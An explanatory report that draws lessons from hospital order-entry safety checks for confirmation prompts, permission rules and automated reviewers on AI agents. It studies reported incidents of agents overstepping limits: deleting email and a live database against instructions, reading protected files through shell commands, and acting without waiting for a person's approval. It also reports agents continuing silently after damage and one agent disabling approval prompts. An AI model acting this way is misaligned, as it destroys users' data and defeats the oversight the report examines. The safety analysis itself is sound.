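From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three versions of the ordering system and recorded 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group saw no prompt. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. A third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

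The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). These events are rare, so their number fell by almost the same percentages. The two intervals do not overlap, so retyping clearly worked better. Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session, a figure quoted in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).

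Both prompts probably prevented a larger share of the real errors than these percentages suggest, because about a quarter of the events were not wrong-patient orders and an identity check would have had little effect on those. If it had no effect on them, the click prevented about 21% of the real errors that the measure can detect, and retyping prevented just over half.

The trial does not show why retyping worked better. Retyping takes longer than clicking, makes clinicians think about which patient they mean, and lets the software check what they typed against the open record. If a clinician has the wrong record open, typing the intended patient's initials will usually stop the order, while clicking "confirm" lets it through. A clinician who copies the details from the wrong record will still pass the check.

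St. Barnabas Hospital in New York used a similar check in its emergency department, which asked clinicians for the patient's initials and year of birth. If these didn't match the open record, the clinician could correct a typing error, but a second mismatch blocked the order. Wrong-patient orders fell by 35%, from about six a week to four. This is weaker evidence than the randomized trial because the hospital compared the periods before and after the change. The second period also lasted only eight weeks and included about 32 errors. The check initially added 6.2 seconds to each session, but it added 4.0 seconds for clinicians more familiar with it.

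### A short forced delay

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a delay instead of retyping. In five New York emergency departments, a dialog showed the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session, and clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm it. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The reduction remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

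The fall was nearly twice as large as the one from Adelman's single click, which suggests that a short wait helps. But the comparison is rough because the two studies took place in different hospitals and nobody randomly assigned clinicians to the delay.

After two years the error rate was still 24.8% lower than before the dialog, so most of the effect lasted. This is much more encouraging than the app-store experiment, in which an unchanging warning lost much of its effect within three weeks. Staff turnover may be part of the reason. Resident doctors, who move on after a few years of training, placed 51% of the orders, according to The Hospitalist's 2015 summary of the study, so some of them may have been fairly new to the dialog. Other changes at the hospitals in that time could also have affected the error rate.

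The result also shows that a prompt can work when errors are very rare. About 2 in 1,000 orders were for the wrong patient, the same rate as in the earlier hypothetical example of agent prompts.

Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the dialog, and 4.9 seconds when they reported that they had the wrong patient. This added only about two minutes to a shift, but preventing one retract-and-reorder event took about 1,300 dialogs, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

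Most of that time went to preventing errors that clinicians would have corrected within minutes. If those errors are 100 times as common as the ones that reach a patient, and the dialog prevents the same share of each, stopping one order from reaching the wrong patient takes about 150 hours. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but hardly for a routine blood test. A hospital could save much of the time by showing the dialog only for the riskiest orders.

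### Making patients easier to tell apart

Some hospitals reduce wrong-patient orders without asking clinicians to confirm the patient. Newborns often shared temporary names such as "Babygirl", so one neonatal intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl". Columbia University reports that this reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 36%.

Patient photographs may work in a similar way. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered 2.6 million orders and found fewer errors when the patient's photo appeared at the top of the record, with no extra time needed. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of an error with a photo at a children's hospital system (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Neither study randomly assigned photographs, so patients with photos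 may have differed in other ways.

Spector and colleagues report that a randomized trial of 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found no fewer wrong-patient orders when clinicians could open only one patient's record at a time than when they could open up to four. US government guidance had recommended the one-record limit.

### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Ordering systems also warn clinicians when two drugs could interact dangerously, and clinicians override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support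 systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

An override rate is a kind of approval rate, so it doesn't show how many dangerous orders clinicians missed. A doctor may have good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact and watch the patient closely, and "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding an alert. Researchers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, depending on the study. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

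Alerts can still be useful when clinicians override most of them. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), 58 of 69 studies of various prescribing alerts reported an improvement in prescribing. But most of the studies were low quality, and a smaller share of the randomized trials (8 of 13) reported an improvement.

The number of alerts is part of the problem. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours in total, or roughly five seconds per alert. Clinicians spent about as long on Green's identity dialog, but five seconds is little time to weigh up a drug interaction.

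Making clinicians respond to an alert does not necessarily help. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to an alert that required a response or one that did not. Both alerts were about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common class of painkillers. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

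### A block that worked and delayed treatment

Strom and his colleagues also tested a much stronger alert, which they called a "nearly hard stop", in two Philadelphia hospitals. It warned against combining warfarin with an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get the order through only by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

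Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, reports that after 57.2% of the blocks, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure was 13.5% in the control group, where pharmacists contacted prescribers as usual. This is a large effect, but the ten-minute measure may exaggerate it. Some clinicians in the control group may have changed the prescription later, after hearing from the pharmacist, and some whose orders were blocked may have obtained the drug by phone.

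The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

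Four of the 194 blocks (about 2%) were false refusals that caused delays. That rate is low, but it was enough to end the trial. The main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so the trial cannot show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. The ethics board had initially objected to the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

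The combination was dangerous for most patients but necessary for some. The designers built in one medical exception, and clinicians had to phone about any others. A company that blocks a class of agent actions faces the same difficulty. If the block protects against serious harm, employees need a quick way to reach someone who can grant an exception, and the company needs to check whether employees use it.

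### Which agent actions resemble a wrong-patient order

A clinician only has to compare two names to answer an identity check, which takes a few seconds and no special knowledge. Answering a drug interaction alert requires weighing the risk of the interaction against the patient's need for the drug. The clinician may have done this before the alert appeared, in which case heeding it would mean reversing a deliberate decision rather than correcting a slip.

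Someone supervising an AI agent is in a similar position to the clinician checking a patient's identity when the agent has chosen the wrong target for an otherwise sensible action:

| Agent's action | What the user already knows | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing a contract | Who should receive it | The agent picks someone else with the same first name |
| Paying an invoice | Which account should pay | The agent charges a personal card instead of the company's |
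| Deleting old records | Which database they are in | The agent connects to the live database instead of the test copy |
| Running a long, unfamiliar command | Often only the goal | The command has a side effect that the user doesn't recognize |

For the first three actions, a prompt can show the target in words the user will recognize, such as the recipient's full name and employer. A random string that identifies a database is useless to someone who has never seen it. Giving the live and test databases clearly different names should help, for the same reason that "Wendysgirl" was safer than "Babygirl". For the most damaging actions, the software could require the user to type the target's name from memory and refuse to continue if it didn't match. The prompt should not display the name, because the user could then copy it without thinking. Researchers have also tried making people who review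 agents' actions write something, as described below.

Users often know the right target before the agent starts work, so they could list the permitted recipients, accounts or databases in advance. The software could then ask for confirmation only when the agent chose a different one. Hospitals can't do this as easily because clinicians move between patients all day.

The hospital results offer less guidance on prompts to confirm an unfamiliar command, which are closer to drug alerts. The user may be even less able to judge the command than a doctor is to judge a drug alert, since the doctor has medical training and knows the patient.

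Confirming the patient also doesn't catch other kinds of error. In 2018 clinicians at one large health system canceled 385,965 orders within 30 minutes of placing them. Spector and colleagues classify 3% of these as wrong-patient orders. In 29%, the clinician reordered for the same patient with a different detail, such as the dose. Similarly, an AI agent that sends the wrong file to the right client would pass a check on the recipient.

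## Incidents in which AI agents did damage: was anyone asked first?

Hospitals can count wrong-patient orders by searching their ordering records. Nobody has a comparable record of AI agents' errors, so the evidence comes from users' complaints, security researchers' reports and tests in simulated workplaces. In many of these cases, nobody had a chance to refuse the harmful action, because the user had switched the prompts off or because only a sentence in the agent's instructions required it to ask.

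### What 290 public reports describe

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without prompts. Most reports (205) came from GitHub, a site where users share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

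Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved agents overwriting files, 39% involved agents deleting them, and 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords. Some of the loss was permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users could not rely on it to tell them about the damage.

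These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions they were drawn from. Claude Code appears most often, in 97 reports, but that may only reflect how many people use it. The reports also can't show how often prompts work, because someone who reads a prompt and refuses a destructive command has little reason to report it.

Other collections of complaints have the same weakness. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. It warns that people are more likely to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. It also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, so the worst cases may be underreported.

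### Which step failed

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the reports by cause. The table matches six of these causes to steps in the chain from prompt to prevented harm. A report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Cause | Reports (of 290) | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The user let actions run without prompts | 80 | The prompts were off |
| The prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 | The user couldn't understand it |
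| A shell command got around the rules for the agent's file tools | 77 | The restriction didn't bind |
| A filter checked the command's wording, not its effect | 52 | The filter let harmful commands through |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 38 | Nothing enforced the instruction |
| The instruction dropped out of the model's working memory | 28 | Nothing enforced the instruction |

The first two rows make up what the study calls user review, which was a factor in 105 reports (36%). The rows add up to 111 because six reports involved both. According to Zhong and colleagues, people turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. The study doesn't separately count people who approved a clear prompt by reflex, so the 105 reports don't show how often that happened.

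Approval prompts can be unclear. When a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, it requested approval for a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked again about the editing command in that line. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because one that looks routine, such as "python3 setup.py", runs whatever code is in that file.

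The next two rows concern the harness, the software that carries out the actions a model requests. A harness can block the agent's built-in reading tool from opening a file, but in several reports the agent then read the same file with a shell command. Similarly, a filter that blocks the usual shell command for deleting a file may miss a line of Python that deletes it.

Strict rules can also lead users to remove their own protection. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

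### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her account. She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

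The process failed at the first step because no confirmation prompt appeared. Yue had asked for one, but only in the text of her request, and nothing in her setup blocked deletions until she answered. Nothing forced the agent to obey her later order to stop, either.

The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. It probably failed on her real inbox because there was too much mail for the model's working memory. When a long session fills that memory, the harness condenses the earlier part, and an instruction can be lost. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 reports, and point out that a better model alone can't solve the problem, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

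When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This is poor evidence that the rule was still in its memory when it deleted the messages. Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if it had lost the rule before the deletion.

### The Replit database

The same step failed in a well-known incident from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the coding service Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told it to make no changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database. His instruction did not remove the access the agent needed to delete the data.

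Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This is a stronger remedy than giving the agent a more emphatic instruction, because if an agent can reach only a test copy, a destructive command does limited damage whether or not the agent asks first.

### Telling an agent to ask and making it wait

When a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything, the instruction becomes part of the model's input. At each step, the model must determine whether the rule applies and, if it does, produce a question instead of a command. If it produces a deletion command, the harness runs it.

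With an enforced gate, the model's request to delete something goes to the harness, which holds it until the person answers. The model can't skip the question because it can't delete anything itself. In the earlier formula, the probability that a prompt appears is therefore close to 1 for every action the gate covers.

It is difficult to make permission rules cover every route to the same harm. Claude's email tool created a draft without asking, even though Michael and Roesner had set it to require approval. Similarly, the 77 reports describe shell commands getting around file rules.

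Zhong and colleagues tried to close that gap with YoloFS, which attaches the rules to the files. YoloFS blocks any command that tries to read a protected password file until the user decides whether to allow it. It also holds the agent's changes for the user to review at the end, instead of asking about each one. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer responses from the user than the usual setup, with the same 99% success rate. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it can't hold deletions in an online mailbox for review.

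Instructions do make a difference, however. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless coding tasks and checked for overreach, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but it overreached 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks. They suspect that the agent was responding to the statement's wording rather than working out the task's limits for itself. Most users don't write such a statement for every request.

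*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds that OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, overreached much less in these tests than Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. That fits the idea that asking helps, but the products also differ in other ways.

### OpenAI's rules on when its agents must ask

OpenAI has required its computer-using agents to ask for confirmation since the first one, Operator. The *Operator System Card* says that Operator asked before critical actions. Its successor, o3 Operator, had to ask before completing a transaction, and OpenAI required a "Watch Mode" on high-risk sites such as email.

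At first, OpenAI trained a single set of confirmation rules into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a switch to written rules that the model receives with each task and is trained to follow. OpenAI can now correct the rules quickly, and developers can adjust them for their own products, so the same model may ask for confirmation more often in one product than in another. OpenAI also checks whether the model asks for confirmation unnecessarily.

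OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how much the written rules help. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often something went wrong, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak.

| Model | Any bad outcome: without rules | Any bad outcome: with rules | Unauthorized transactions: without rules | Unauthorized transactions: with rules |
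|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The rules more than halved the rate of bad outcomes for the three older models. They made little difference overall for Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions and which rarely went wrong even without the rules. Still, even with rules about when to ask, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. These figures measure outcomes, so they don't show how often the models asked when they should have.

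An agent may also ask for permission but act before anyone answers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, Astra noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated. An enforced gate would have blocked the action until a person replied.

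A clear instruction helped here too. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

Long-running agents have more opportunities to lose track of what they are allowed to do. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. Moderate overreach occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe cases.

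### How often agents overreach without asking

The broadest test of overreach is *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks, ranging from office work to healthcare. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent overreaches if it posts the user's code there from the user's account.

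The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. They left the forbidden action possible so that only the model's judgment could prevent it. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the setup. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%).

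The researchers built the tasks around situations known to cause overreach, so the 19.2% figure is not a rate for everyday use. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct damage, so the figure is not a rate of harm either. The researchers also looked only for actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other overreach. *SNARE* (2026), a separate set of tests for coding agents, found overreach in 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks. The close match is probably a coincidence, because each result depends on how tempting the researchers made overreach.

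Agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did this most often (45.6% of its runs) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Not every task called for a question, so these figures don't measure how often agents failed to ask when they should have.

Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked something before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreaching were 40% lower when the agent asked. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask, and tasks that prompt questions may differ from other tasks in other ways. The simulated user had instructions to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a real person might approve some out of habit.

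Agents overreached in 1,315 runs. In 1,002 of these they never asked the user anything, and in another 214 they asked only after the first forbidden action. So in 92% of the runs with overreach, even a fully attentive user had no chance to refuse the first forbidden action.

Severe overreach is much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using simulated tools. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 responses (about 1 in 1,600) for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one flagged case, a user had asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge the changes once they met the required conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the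 setting that made it ask before each action.

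## Claude Code's permission prompts

In Manual mode, a command that triggers a permission prompt can't run until the user approves it, so stopping a harmful command at that point depends on the user. Anthropic has published data on how users answer these prompts and has run an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people caught.

### What the tool asks about by default

Claude Code launched with what is now Manual mode, which asked for approval before changing files, running shell commands or using the network. A few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, ran without approval, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. *How we contain Claude across products* says Anthropic thought these prompts workable because the average user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risk.

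A prompt shows a short description of the action, the command itself and a list of answers. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the command runs a project's tests, and the user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that start the same way, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No".

One click on "Don't ask again" creates a standing rule. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the rule is permanent for a shell command in that project, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. Refusing takes more effort, because if the user picks "No" without typing a comment, the agent usually stops work and waits for new instructions. Approving a command permanently is therefore the easiest choice, both at the first prompt and later.

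Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed what it calls approval fatigue. It responded with a sandbox in which the agent can write only to its workspace and has no network access by default. The agent can do less damage there, so it works mostly without interruption, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

### What auto mode does instead

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules to each action, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It then lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the automated reviewer.

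The reviewer works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent visits. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. Leaving out the web pages keeps the reviewer from reading instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

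More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or interfering with other people's work. The reviewer also considers whether the user authorized the action. In Anthropic's example, an agent told to "clean up old branches" tried to delete copies of the code from a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the reviewer should block the deletion.

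After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. A false refusal therefore usually leads to one more attempt, whereas a false refusal by a person can halt the work.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to release anything until they have checked it. The reviewer then blocks matching actions, a safeguard that Summer Yue's setup lacked. But it rereads the limit from the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

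Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time but gives users fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan.

### How users answer, and how often they avoid the question

Careful and careless users could both produce the 97% approval rate, as the earlier table of imaginary reviewers shows. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March and May 2026, so the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from about 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

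The rate also excludes the many actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had given up most of the protection that prompts offer.

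Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it runs, so some of its advantage over manual approval comes from checking actions that users would never have seen.

In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely.

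That is plausible, because a plan describes the work in terms the user can compare with their goal, and there are far fewer plans than commands. But users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. For example, a user who wants a different layout for a web page rejects the plan without catching anything harmful. Neither the 39% nor the 3% therefore measures how often users catch harmful actions.

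Even people who push back may not reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

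Because both options were reasonable, the trial can't show whether the analysts would have accepted a harmful plan. But it suggests that a user can question a plan, request changes and still leave most of the important choices to the agent.

A plan also covers more than a single command does. If the user approves it with "Yes, and use auto mode", the agent can carry out the whole plan with few or no further prompts. Users may be right to focus their attention on reviewing the plan, but a plan rarely lists every command, and a harmful one may appear only when something goes wrong during the work.

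### The experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic announced the switch to auto mode in August 2026, it published an experiment to support the decision. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

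The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
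| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having both a person and a model review commands would have made almost no difference in this experiment, although one might expect them to make different mistakes. If an objection from either had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 15%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some of the missed commands may have looked less dangerous to both the testers and the model.

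The extra protection would also take a lot of time. The testers caught one additional command for roughly every 175 dangerous ones. If 2 in 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions, as in the earlier hypothetical, people would have to answer about 88,000 prompts for each additional catch, which would take about 24 hours at one second per prompt.

### The fall in the catch rate during a session

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

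The fall fits psychologists' findings on habituation, rare targets and complacency, but the experiment is weaker evidence of fading attention than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people rather than the same people early and late. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in this group or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

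Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help in interpreting the catch rates. Suppose they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general. Early in a session, they would then have been almost six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. After 50 prompts, they would have been less than twice as likely, and so would barely have distinguished between the two.

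The students in the app-store experiment did much better even after three weeks, but they knew exactly which permissions to reject and saw them often. Claude Code's testers had to recognize the danger themselves, and it came up only once.

### Does the result apply to real users?

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. In the same announcement, it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, so the figure for human testers is unlikely to be simply wrong. The choice of commands is a greater concern, because Anthropic does not list them or say how many different ones it used. If they resembled the actions that auto mode's rules already describe, the test would have favored auto mode.

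The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. Laboratory studies of certificate warnings, for example, made people look more careless than they were in ordinary use. However, people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, and many developers are in a hurry. The catch rate for real users could be well above 13.6%, but this experiment can't show by how much.

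The catch rate could also be lower in practice, because every tester in the experiment saw a prompt, while a quarter of real sessions start with nearly all prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and users caught 13.6% of those that produced a prompt, they would catch about 10% overall.

The result also comes from ordinary prompts, which were frequent, similar and easy to approve. It is a poor guide to how people would respond to a prompt that appeared rarely, explained the consequences or required more than a click.

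None of this is likely to reverse the comparison for typical users. Their catch rate would have to be more than six times the testers' rate, or 75 percentage points higher, to match auto mode's. The comparison is much less certain for careful reviewers. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already examined every action. The August experiment suggests that few people do so for long, but it does not show that those who do would be better off switching to auto mode.

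### Harmful actions in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions, where users had something to lose. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10, separately for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

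Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ this much even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose one session in every 10,000 causes serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag all of these. Suppose they also flag 15 harmless sessions in every 10,000 with manual approval and 41 in auto mode. Serious harm would then appear in 1 of 16 flagged sessions (6.3%) with manual approval and 1 of 42 (2.4%) in auto mode, which matches the comparison Anthropic reports.

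Nobody outside the company knows whether the flagging differed in this way. It might have if, for example, the safety systems flagged sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous action. Those sessions would count toward the auto mode total even though the blocked action did no harm.

Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and people who worked on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Their sessions had more potential for severe harm however they answered the prompts. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

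The comparison adds some support to the experiment because its result agrees and it doesn't have the experiment's problem of low stakes. By itself, it would be weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

### What auto mode misses

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. Besides running its own tests, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, which inserted constructed attacks into records of real coding sessions. The results are below.

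| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach by Claude Code inside Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Constructed attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before improvements | Not reported | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Not reported | 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from cases where the agent was trying to help and went too far. With 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The set includes actions that employees had refused at the time, so people working on their own projects do catch some overreach.

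In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A person can also find it hard to decide what a vague request permits, but the user knows what they meant. This is a reason to keep asking the user some questions, even if a model is better at spotting dangerous commands.

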